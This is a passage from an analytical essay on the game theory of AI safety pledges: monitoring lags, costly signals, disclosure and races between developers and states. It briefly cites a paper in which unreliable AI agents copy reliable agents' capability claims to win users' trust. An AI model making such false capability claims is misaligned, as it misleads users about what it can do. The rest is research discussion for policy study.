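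With these values, the reversal occurs only when firms put the chance between about 7% and 12%, a low range because the values describe very patient firms. If r is 1 instead of 0.1, the range becomes about 31% to 48%, which is a plausible level of trust between rival companies or governments. A modest improvement in monitoring could then destroy an agreement that a larger improvement would have replaced with a workable alternative.

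This is consistent with the finding that a shorter lag never makes pacing harder. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms learn after a delay that a rival has advanced, and learning sooner only lets them respond sooner. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms learn that a rival has stopped, and a firm can exploit this by making the rival stop first.

### More rivals, disputed risks and chosen delays

Both papers' results on delay are for two firms. With instant news, the argument for stopping extends to any number of firms, because each firm that stops knows the rest will see it and follow. Delay makes this harder with more firms, because some rivals will notice later than others. If four rivals each notice a stop after an independent random delay that averages one month, the last notices after about two months on average. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, found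 that adding labs makes each one race harder, and that one lab's restraint does not slow the others. The longest tolerable lag is therefore probably shorter when more companies are competing.

Unlike real developers, the firms in both papers also know how dangerous the technology is and agree about it. In the illustration with an L* of 0.35, a firm that put the hazard at 0.6 would tolerate a lag of only 0.09, while one that put it at 0.9 would tolerate 0.61. The less worried firm sets the limit on lag, so agreement on the evidence of danger could help a pacing pledge as much as faster monitoring.

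The finding that high risk sustains pacing at any lag also depends on the kind of risk. Pacing firms in the model face no danger, so they have a safe future to protect. *Racing to Ruin* includes a variant in which the danger persists after every firm has stopped. In that variant, firms hold back because of how quickly the risk grows, and adding the same amount of risk at every level of technology prolongs the race, because firms have less left to lose. In another race model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe does not deter firms.

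The least realistic assumption may be that nobody chooses the lag. Companies decide when to release their models, and since B(L) rises with the lag, a firm that plans to break away has a reason to keep its models internal for longer. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected AI labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, while 20% expected a public release. Holding a model back delays the income from it, which should discourage companies from doing so. But one participant expected companies to keep their best model and sell cheaper ones trained from it, which would offset some of the delayed income.

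Participants also suggested that an internal model could speed up its developer's research. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a hidden model brings no benefit until its release, and the secret lead grows at a steady rate. If the hidden model helps build the next one, the lead grows faster and faster, and L* is shorter than the formula implies.

The longest tolerable delay in detection is also likely to shrink during an agreement. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, both sides' computing power keeps growing while their AI capabilities do not, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two. Monitoring that takes ten months to detect a secret advance would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

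Faster detection is possible but costs more, and in Gan's main example, after about 19 months it costs more than the countries gain from the pause. That limit falls to about 11 months if a country needs two months to restart its own programme after discovering a breach, or if computing power doubles every three months instead of every six. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to almost 32 months. These figures are not forecasts, but they show why monitoring that is fast enough when countries sign an agreement may need to become faster every year.

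## Which costly actions can make a pledge believable

Monitoring is expensive, so it would help if a developer could show through its own conduct that it will keep its pledge. Saying so is the easiest way, but economists call a statement cheap talk when it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. Listeners can learn something from cheap talk, but they learn less as the speaker's interests diverge from theirs.

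### What cheap talk can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who hears the sender's report, then takes an action that affects them both. Suppose a developer privately knows how capable its model is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. A regulator wants the strictness of the safeguards to match that number, but the developer wants it 10 points lower. If the regulator believed exact figures, a developer with a model at 80 would report 70. The regulator would expect this and add 10, so the developer would report 60 instead. Exact figures would soon give the regulator no useful information.

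A vaguer report can still be believable. The developer says only whether its model is above or below 70, and the regulator sets the strictness at the middle of the reported band, which is 85 or 35. A developer whose model is at exactly 70 would like 60, which is equally far from 85 and 35, so developers on either side of 70 do best to tell the truth. If the developer wanted safeguards only 5 points lower, its reports could distinguish three bands. If it wanted them 25 or more points lower, its reports would convey nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved that reports in their model always take this banded form and become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

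A developer that is keeping its safety pledge and one that is hiding a breach can both want outsiders to trust them. Both will make whatever free statement wins that trust, so outsiders can't use it to tell the two apart. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) reaches the same result for networks in which AI agents advertise their abilities to each other. Unreliable agents copy the claims of reliable ones, users treat them all alike, and agents gain nothing by investing in reliability. The paper's remedy is to ensure that agents lose more than they gain by making false claims, which may be impossible if nobody can devise a credible test or if a dishonest agent can return under a new identity.

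### A cost that falls harder on the dishonest

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows how a costly action can convey information that a statement alone cannot. In its example, some job applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2, but the employer cannot tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so they don't get the education. The more productive ones spend 0.75 for the same gain, so they do. Education then reveals who is more productive, even though in this example it doesn't make anyone better at the job.

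In Spence's model, a signal informs the employer only if it costs less for the applicants the employer wants. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. A costly signal, in this sense, is an action that others believe because it would cost a dishonest party more than an honest one.

Suppose outsiders' trust is worth 6 to a developer, which can try to win it by admitting auditors. Admitting them costs 2 in staff time if the developer is keeping its pledge, and 9 if it is hiding a breach that the auditors may find. The table shows what each developer would gain if its action won outsiders' trust.

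| Action | Developer keeping its pledge | Developer hiding a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free statement | +6 | +6 | Both make it |
| Audit that costs 2 or 9 | +4 | −3 | Only the first admits auditors |
| Audit that exposes trade secrets and costs both 7 | −1 | −1 | Neither admits auditors |

Only the audit that costs a compliant developer 2 and a violator 9 distinguishes between them, because the value of trust lies between those costs. Raising the cost for both would not help, and making the audit more superficial would do harm, since a violator that expected to lose only 4 would let the auditors in. A good audit can also fail if trust becomes more valuable. If a government exempted trusted developers from a licensing rule, for example, trust might be worth 10, and the violator would risk losing 9 and admit the same auditors.

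The honest developer's cost of 2 adds nothing to the signal's credibility. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a credible signal has to be costly for a dishonest sender but not necessarily for an honest one. Yoder argues, however, that states find it harder to reassure a rival than to convince it that they are willing to fight, partly because the main reassuring actions leave even an honest state more vulnerable. An audit that exposes trade secrets likewise leaves even an honest developer more vulnerable.

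Signalling can also leave honest parties worse off than if nobody signalled, as Spence found for both groups of applicants. If 80% of developers keep their pledges and outsiders trust every developer equally, that trust is worth 4.8 to each. A careful developer would be better off with this than with audits, which leave it with 4 after a cost of 2. But once outsiders expect audits, it cannot avoid that cost by refusing one, because they would take it for a violator.

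A signal that distinguishes between parties on one question may not do so on another. Spence noted that a characteristic could be informative for some jobs and useless for others. An audit of a developer's computer security, for example, might expose careless companies, but a well-defended company that hides its test results could pass as easily as one that discloses them.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

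In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a threat or promise costly. They can tie their hands by creating a penalty that they suffer only if they fail to follow through, such as the anger of voters who heard the promise. Schelling's house buyer did this with his bet. Leaders can also sink costs by spending money at once, as when they mobilise troops.

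In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. But Fearon noted that the logic ruling out bluffing does not seem to hold in every real case. Real actions often combine the two kinds of signal. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) pointed out that mobilising troops sinks a cost and also ties hands, because it improves the chance of winning a war. When he modelled the two effects together, bluffing became possible.

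An AI developer ties its hands by publishing a pledge that customers, staff and regulators can punish it for breaking. Suppose again that the developer gains 6 from being trusted and loses 9 if a breach comes to light. If exposure were certain, a developer that planned to break the pledge would lose 3 overall by making it, so it would not sign. If the chance of exposure is below two-thirds, the same developer can expect to gain by signing. At 10%, its expected penalty is only 0.9, which leaves an expected gain of 5.1. Hiding capabilities makes exposure less likely, so the penalty deters less and outsiders can no longer take a signature as evidence that the signer intends to comply.

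Even a breach that everyone can see may go unpunished. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. A developer's investors might similarly welcome the end of an expensive pause.

A developer sinks a cost when it spends heavily on a safety laboratory. Outsiders can see the building and the staff even if they know nothing about the company's latest model, so hiding capabilities does not weaken this signal. But the money is gone whether or not the developer keeps its pledge, so the spending does not change whether keeping the pledge is in the developer's interest when it comes due.

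Sunk costs may not even reveal what the developer intends now. Patell and Guest argue that a state planning aggression gains more from its rivals' trust than a peaceful state does, so it will spend at least as much to win it. Suppose trust is worth 6 to an honest developer and 16 to a dishonest one, because it also lets the dishonest one carry out a breach worth 10. Both will build the laboratory if it costs 5, but only the dishonest developer will if it costs 8, so there is no price at which only the honest developer builds it.

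Patell and Guest identify two further problems, which apply to companies as well as states. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may be small compared with what a party could gain once it has much more powerful AI. The second, the type shift problem, is that a party's aims can change, although they are fixed in the standard models. A company's founders might spend a fortune to prove their sincerity and then lose control of the company before they have to act on the pledge.

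Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, extended Fearon's scheme by asking when the sender pays and whether the payment depends on its later conduct. This yields two more kinds of signal:

- **Installment costs** fall due in the future whatever the sender does. The upkeep of a foreign military base is an example. If the sender can stop paying, it has a new commitment problem, and it may need to tie its hands to solve it.
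- **Reducible costs** are ones that the sender pays at once but can offset by following through. A state that builds bomb shelters, for example, recovers some of the expense through lower losses if it carries out its threat to fight.

Quek tested all four kinds on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over territory and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. Different groups learned that the signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs made the threat more credible only at 10, while reducible costs did so even at 2. But the experimenters told participants how costly the signal was, so the results do not show how people judge a penalty that depends on someone discovering a secret. The study also covered only threats, and Yoder's argument suggests that reassurances would be harder to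 make credible.

For a developer, a reducible cost could be a deposit that a third party returns if the developer keeps its pledge. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs among the more promising signals, but warn that a party could wait for its refund and then break its promise. Hidden capability creates another problem. If the third party returns the deposit unless somebody proves a breach, a developer that hides its breach well gets its money back. If the third party keeps the deposit until the developer proves compliance, hiding a breach is not enough to recover the money, but an honest developer also loses its deposit unless it can prove that it complied.

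### Pledges made far below the threshold

A threshold pledge costs little to sign when the threshold is far away. Suppose a pledge requires a pause that would cost a developer 50, and the developer sees a 2% chance of crossing the threshold while the pledge is in force. If it intends to keep the pledge, its expected cost is 1, so it signs to gain trust worth 6. A developer that intends to break the pledge would have a 10% chance of being exposed and losing 40 if it crossed the threshold, so its expected cost is only 0.08. Both sign, so outsiders learn almost nothing about what either would do at the threshold.

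Signing later does not necessarily reveal more. If the chance of crossing rises to 60%, the developer that would keep its pledge expects to lose 30 from pausing and no longer signs, while the one that would break it expects a penalty of only 2.4 and still signs. When breaches are hard to detect, a demanding pledge can therefore attract mainly developers who do not mean it. For signing to attract only the sincere developer, the expected penalty for a breach would have to exceed the 50 lost by pausing, which is the detection condition again, and trust would have to be worth more than the 30 that the sincere developer expects to lose.

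Yoder describes a similar weakness in the assurances of rising states. A state that is still weak may cooperate because others can punish it if it does not, so its good behaviour is little evidence of what it will do once it is strong. A company whose models are far behind the leaders' may likewise support strict limits that it does not expect to reach. OpenAI and Samsung Electronics agreed to the same commitments at Seoul, but OpenAI was likely to have to act on the promise to stop development much sooner.

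Outsiders may not know how much of a burden a pledge places on the developer that signs it. A developer with an internal model just below the threshold takes on a real burden by signing, but if nobody knows about the model, it gets no more credit than a company the pledge barely restricts. The developer could earn more credit by publishing results that show its model is close to the threshold and then reaffirming the pledge, because outsiders would see that it was accepting a likely burden.

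### Two applications to AI

In October 2023, the year before the Seoul commitments, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied Quek's four kinds of signal to AI in *Decoding Intentions*. The paper argues that governments and companies can use costly signals to clarify their intentions and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example from CSET |
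|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Continuing verification and tools to account for AI chips |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it can recover some of the cost | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

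These examples differ in how well they meet Spence's condition. A testing facility costs an honest and a dishonest developer about the same, and both can use it to improve their products. Accounting for chips is more promising because it could expose a secret training run, and only a violator needs to fear that exposure. It helps mainly by raising the chance of detection, and the size of the installments hardly matters. CSET defines costly signals as ones for which the sender pays if it backs down. This definition fits only some of its four categories, because the sender pays sunk and installment costs even if it keeps its word.

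Anthropic held back its model Claude until another company had released a similarly capable one. A CSET case study on the release of language models describes this decision as an installment cost. Anthropic gave up income by waiting, but the delay could signal restraint only to people who knew it had a model to release. Others could not tell whether Anthropic was holding back a finished model or had not finished one.

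CSET acknowledges that others may misread signals and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. It also says that the openness signalling requires can conflict with the need for privacy and security. It advises officials to include costly signals in exercises and discussions with allies and rivals, so that each side learns how the other interprets them.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, starts from evolutionary game theory, in which signals acquire their meaning through use. Beneficence signalling covers every way developers show that their technology and methods are good for society, including ethics principles, fairness scores and agreements to admit auditors. Rosenstock argues that a statement of principle signals good intentions only if the companies that make it reliably behave better than those that do not.

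Rosenstock treats being costly and being hard to fake as two ways of describing the same protection that keeps a signal honest. A gazelle that leaps high when it sees a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, and a slow gazelle cannot easily copy it. By contrast, harmless frogs can and do copy the bright colours that poisonous frogs use as a warning. Rosenstock also draws on an earlier model, developed with O'Connor, of a repeated game in which players can apologise after cheating. Cooperation can evolve in this game if apologies are costly enough or hard enough to fake, but the same players must meet repeatedly and some must be willing to risk trusting an apology at the start.

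Rewarding a signal can destroy its meaning. Rosenstock cites a British colonial bounty on dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed cobras. If governments rewarded AI companies for publishing safety policies, companies might produce more policies without becoming any safer. Rosenstock therefore recommends looking for signals that are hard to separate from good conduct. Rosenstock also questions the focus on credible commitments, because AI work is often too complex for outsiders to judge whether a company has kept its word. The alternative Rosenstock suggests is to look for broader evidence that a company is trustworthy.

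*Beneficence Signaling* offers a conceptual framework without a new formal model of AI companies. It relies on people eventually learning whether a signal was true. In one example, a shopper buys a bag of rice labelled 5 kg, finds that it weighs 2 kg and stops trusting the seller. Employers in Spence's model also learn how productive people are after hiring them, and can then correct their beliefs about education. Outsiders who cannot examine an internal model have no such check on a developer's claims, and Rosenstock recognises that deception can persist because developers know more than outsiders. Learning from experience is even harder with a threshold pledge, because the developer may have to act on it only once.

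## Why developers and states stay silent, and when silence lowers risk

An honest developer with proof may not need an expensive signal. Outsiders can check a test result, so a developer can withhold it but not fake it. In 1981, economists showed that, under simple conditions, this is enough to make even parties with something to hide reveal the whole truth.

### How silence unravels

Suppose each developer has a safety score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and holds a certificate that proves its score. Publishing the certificate is free, and every developer wants customers to think its score is high. If nobody published, customers would assume the average score of 50, so every developer above 50 would publish. Customers would then realise that the silent developers average 25, so those above 25 would publish too, followed by those above 12.5. This continues until only the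 worst developer is silent, and customers can work out its score.

Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, give the classic statements of this unravelling result. In one of Milgrom's applications, customers assume that anything a salesman leaves out about a product counts against it. If AI developers were in the same position, disclosure pledges would be unnecessary, because outsiders would treat silence about a test as a failed test.

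Unravelling requires outsiders to know that the developer has a result. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose only three-quarters of developers have run the safety test, and customers cannot tell which. Developers that score below 33 then stay silent. They make up half of the silent group and average about 17, while the other half never ran the test and would average 50. Customers therefore estimate any silent developer's score at 33, and nobody with a lower score gains by publishing. Even if 99% of developers have a result, those scoring below about 9 can stay silent and be mistaken for the 1% that do not.

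A developer with a bad result benefits from doubt about whether it ran the test. A rule requiring every developer to run a specific test by a set date would remove that doubt, and could lead developers to publish their results even if the rule did not require publication.

The other weak point is the assumption that publishing is free. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds a cost, such as the help a published result gives competitors. If that cost is 10 points, developers scoring below 20 stay silent. A developer at exactly 20 nets 10 points by publishing, the same as the average score customers assign to silent developers. If the cost is 25 points, half of all developers stay silent.

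In both examples, the developers with the worst scores hide their results. This pattern can change when the secret is a capability, because the developer with the most impressive model may also lose the most if a rival learns about it. Developers also have several audiences, and a result that impresses investors may alarm a regulator, so there is no one kind of result that every developer would rush to publish.

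### States that gain from doubt

A state may want others to think it is more dangerous than it is. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström consider a small power that may have weapons of mass destruction and can refuse a big power's inspectors.

Suppose a big power gains 10 by attacking a small power that is unarmed and loses 40 by attacking one that is armed. It will attack only if it thinks the chance that the small power is armed is below 20%. If 25% of the states that refuse inspection are armed, the big power leaves them all alone. The unarmed states among them are protected as if they had weapons, and they would lose that protection by letting inspectors in. Iraq's conduct before the 2003 invasion is a much-discussed example.

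Silence can reduce danger in this case, because a state that can deter an attack by keeping others guessing has less reason to build weapons. But silence also shields states that are armed, and the protection disappears if too many unarmed states rely on it. If only 15% of the states refusing inspection had weapons, the big power would gain by attacking them.

States also hide capabilities that stop working once a rival knows about them. In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long examine how states choose whether to reveal such capabilities. A navy that has learned to track enemy submarines could deter the enemy by saying so, but it would trade some of its military advantage for that political influence, because the enemy would then try to make its submarines quieter. An AI model that finds unknown flaws in software presents a similar choice, because defenders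 who hear about the flaws will fix them. A company trying to protect the public would want that, but an intelligence agency would lose flaws it could have exploited.

Secrecy can also keep rivals from starting a race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of South Africa, which pursued nuclear weapons from 1971 and put secrecy ahead of speed. It refused international inspection of its reactors, so the United States cut off its nuclear fuel. South Africa assembled its first weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its rivals did not start programmes of their own because they did not know how far behind they were, but the same secrecy would also have hidden a broken promise.

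### Warnings that make rivals speed up

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was withholding its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the software flaws the model could find. The news reached competitors as well as the people who could fix the flaws. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory deciding whether to issue such a warning.

If a lab publishes proof that its model has a dangerous capability, defenders can protect themselves, but a rival may conclude that the lab is ahead and speed up its own research. The rival has to guess how advanced the lab is, and it knows that advanced labs are more likely to make dangerous findings.

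A lab warns if its benefit from doing so is greater than the cost of preparing the report plus the expected loss from the rival's response. If reporting costs vary evenly between 0 and C, the share of labs that warn is

(b − K × x) ÷ C

Here b is the benefit of warning, K is the loss if the rival speeds up, and x is the chance that it does. An advanced lab has a more valuable lead to lose, so its K is higher.

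In the following example, C is 10, and K is 3 for advanced labs and 1 for the others. Among labs that find a dangerous capability, 60% are advanced. The rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks the lab issuing the warning is more than 40% likely to be advanced. This threshold already accounts for the proof of danger making the rival somewhat more cautious.

Let b be 2.3. If the rival never responded to warnings, 23% of each kind of lab would warn. A lab that warned would then have a 60% chance of being advanced, so the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always responded, advanced labs would never warn, because they would lose 3 to gain 2.3. Every warning would then come from a less advanced lab, and the rival would have no reason to speed up. In the only stable outcome where labs issue warnings, the rival responds to half of them. This keeps just enough advanced labs silent to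 leave the rival indifferent between speeding up and not.

Ding's first theorem gives the benefit at which the rival starts responding to every warning. With K_H and K_L as the losses of advanced and other labs, q as the 60% and u as the 40%, it is

K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) ÷ (q − u) = 3 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 2 ÷ 0.2 = 4.6

Below that level, the chance of a response is b ÷ 4.6. The table shows what happens if a subsidy doubles the benefit of warning.

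| | Benefit of 2.3 | Benefit of 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that warn | 8% | 16% |
| Other labs that warn | 18% | 36% |
| Chance that a warning comes from an advanced lab | 40% | 40% |
| Warnings that provoke the rival to speed up | 50% | 100% |
| Dangerous findings that lead to a warning and a speed-up | 6% | 24% |

The subsidy doubles the number of warnings and quadruples the number of times the rival speeds up. Someone who studied only the published warnings would miss this, because the warnings would be just as accurate as before and come from the same mix of labs. That mix stays exactly the same only if all rivals start to respond at the same point. If speeding up burdens some rivals more than others, the share of advanced labs among those issuing warnings rises with the subsidy, though by less than it would if rivals did not adjust.

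A law that forced every lab to publish its dangerous findings would provoke the rival even more often. The rival would know that 60% of the warnings came from advanced labs, so it would respond to all of them.

Whether warnings reduce risk depends on how often they provoke the rival into speeding up. In a second set of figures, from Ding's own example, a warning cuts the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, and a speed-up raises it by 4. Warnings then reduce risk as long as they provoke a speed-up less than 75% of the time.

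| Subsidy for warning | Warnings that provoke the rival | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 100% | +0.077 |

The changes are small partly because only a fifth of projects make a dangerous finding and most labs that make one stay silent. Without a subsidy, voluntary warnings always lower the risk in Ding's model. The lab would suffer from an accident too, so if that is its only reason to warn, it does so only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. But outside rewards can make a warning worthwhile to the lab even when it increases the overall risk.

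Ding then lets labs report confidentially to defenders. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public one, so it cuts the chance of an accident by 2 points instead of 3. With a subsidy of 3.25 on both public and confidential reports, the share of public warnings that provoke the rival falls from 60.6% to 8.3%.

This happens because an advanced lab now has an alternative. It loses 0.25 in protection by reporting confidentially, but loses 3 if a public warning provokes the rival. If public warnings provoked the rival more than 8.3% of the time, every advanced lab would report confidentially, and the rival would have no reason to respond to the remaining public warnings. Labs therefore have less to fear from reporting, and the share of advanced labs that report a dangerous finding through either channel rises from 18% to 31%. The reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159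 percentage points.

Confidential reporting has this benefit only if the reports never leak to the rival. It also makes disclosure pledges hard for the public to check, because a lab that says nothing may have reported confidentially or broken its promise. Outsiders have to trust the recipients, who know which labs have reported.

There is still little evidence that rivals respond in this way. Ding says public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. The announcement also included benchmark results, so competitors did not have to infer everything from the warning. In a clearer case, OpenAI says it launched a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

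### When knowing a rival's position raises risk

In Ding's model, one lab decides whether to reveal something about its progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published as a journal article in 2016) raises a more general objection to openness, that everyone might be safer if no developer knew where the others stood.

In their model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, since precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner, so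 at an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for two teams:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1, maximum capability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum capability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 50% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

When both sides' capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, because its rival would overtake a more careful leader by neglecting safety. The chance of disaster is then 80%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

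When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the risks because they suspect they are behind. A weak team usually loses to a strong one, so the danger arises when both teams are weak. When the maximum capability is high, two weak teams are rarer than a close race, so secrecy is safer. In the second column, however, capability matters less than cutting corners and weak teams are common, so public knowledge is safer.

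Complete ignorance is the safest case in both columns, but developers that test their own models can hardly be completely ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues defended the assumption of ignorance in 2013 by arguing that nobody then knew how hard AI was to build or which route would work.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the answer also depends on luck. In the earlier model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. They added a "decisiveness" parameter, m, which sets how reliably a better performance leads to victory. The chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

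1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference between their scores. At an m of 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning, so giving up safety for a small lead achieves almost nothing. At an m of 30, the same lead gives a 95% chance.

In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m, which measures how strongly a lead determines the winner, is below about 6, and more dangerous when m is higher. At an m of 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning. Close rivals respond strongly to changes in m. If two states know they are level, both can risk being careful when luck matters a lot, but neither can when the slightest lead decides the race.

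Even then, the advantage of secrecy may be small. Emery-Xu and colleagues used an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44 in this illustration. With these values, and with the better performer certain to win, the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* give about a 49% chance of disaster whether capabilities are public or private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low in early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high when the remaining steps are clear. Around 1940, American, Soviet and German scientists were publishing important results on nuclear fission in open journals. As a bomb began to look achievable, American scientists started to conceal their work. If more computing power reliably produces better AI models, the AI race is closer to the decisive end, where knowing a rival's position is more dangerous.

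The paper also uses Cold War cases to contrast close and unequal rivals. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that it was only slightly behind in space. President Eisenhower made the delayed American satellite programme a priority, and it succeeded four months later.

In the same month, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. In 1961, American officials learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while the United States had 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information about Soviet capabilities might have prevented this build-up.

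These examples fit the model but don't test it. The missile case in particular involves a false boast and poor intelligence, so it is better evidence of the danger of exaggerated claims than of the effects of silence. Still, an AI company or government that hides its real progress while hinting that it is far ahead may provoke a race without actually having a lead.

Discovering a large gap also does not always make a race safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model in which a larger gap reduces risk when the rivalry is mild but increases it when the rivalry is bitter.

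### What people do when they can see a rival

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. Online participants played in pairs, each acting as a company. In every round they chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.

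A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, while a single round earned at most 2.4 points. But a winner who had chosen unsafe development in any round could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

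The main analysis covered 338 people. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. The data did not support two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had made in advance: that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices.

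Of the other patterns, the most reliable was that players tended to copy their rival's last move. Among players who had just chosen safe development and were in a typical race position, the odds of switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if their rival had just made the unsafe choice.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who had fallen behind made more unsafe choices when both players had just played safe, but the association was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis, and only narrowly. The researchers had not planned these analyses before collecting the data, and they caution against treating the associations as cause and effect.

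Every player could see their rival's position and previous choice, so the experiment cannot show whether secrecy would have made them more careful. A direct test would hide positions from some pairs and previous choices from others. In the existing data, seeing a rival's previous choice seems to have mattered more than seeing their position.

### A rival's position and a rival's promise

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong and colleagues) makes a case for secrecy about how capable each rival is, but pledges require information about whether rivals are doing what they promised. In its model and that of Emery-Xu and colleagues, nobody makes a promise, and each side chooses its safety level once, without seeing the other's choice. A team that learns its rival is close behind can respond only by taking more risk, because it cannot offer to slow down if the rival does the same.

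Once agreements are possible, information can have the opposite effect. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the threat that sustains pacing works only if each firm can see when the other starts to race. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information can make states better off by letting each adjust to the other's behaviour. But Fudenberg and Koh found in *Racing to Ruin* that faster news about conduct can undermine an agreement to stop on a set date.

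Ideally, a monitor would confirm that a developer is keeping its pledge without revealing how capable its model is. This is easiest when the pledge limits something other than capability. If two developers agree to a limit on computing power, an inspector can report that each is under the limit without saying by how much.

A threshold pledge is harder because it depends on capability itself. A developer that announces it has paused because its model crossed the threshold also shows rivals roughly how capable that model is. The announcement closely resembles the warning in Ding's model, and the most advanced developers have the most reason to avoid making it.

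An inspector could avoid this by issuing the same certificate to a developer whose model is below the threshold and to one whose model is above it but has the promised safeguards. Rivals would learn that both were complying, but not which was ahead. This works only if rivals cannot see the safeguards from outside. They would not notice stronger computer security, for example, but they would probably notice a long pause in releases.

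### Disclosure with conditions attached

Developers might also share more if they could control what the recipient did with the information. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) studied games in which each party submits a binding rule for what it will do and reveal, depending on the rules the others submit.

Their main example is a dispute over territory, adapted from work by Slantchev and Tarar. One country proposes a division, and the other can accept it or go to war. The second country knows whether its army is strong or weak, but the first does not. The second country also has a vulnerable site in one of two places. Inspectors assessing its army would also discover where the site is, and the first country could then attack it.

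Suppose the second country would win a war 70% of the time if it is strong and 30% if it is weak, and fighting would cause each side losses worth a tenth of the territory. A strong country will accept no less than 60% of the territory, and a weak one no less than 20%. If the first country thinks there is more than a one-third chance that its opponent is weak, it does best to offer 20% and risk a war.

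The strong country could prevent this war by admitting inspectors, but it has no reason to. Once the strong country had proved its strength, the first country would offer it 60%, which is no better than fighting, and would also know where to attack. So the strong country stays silent and fights.

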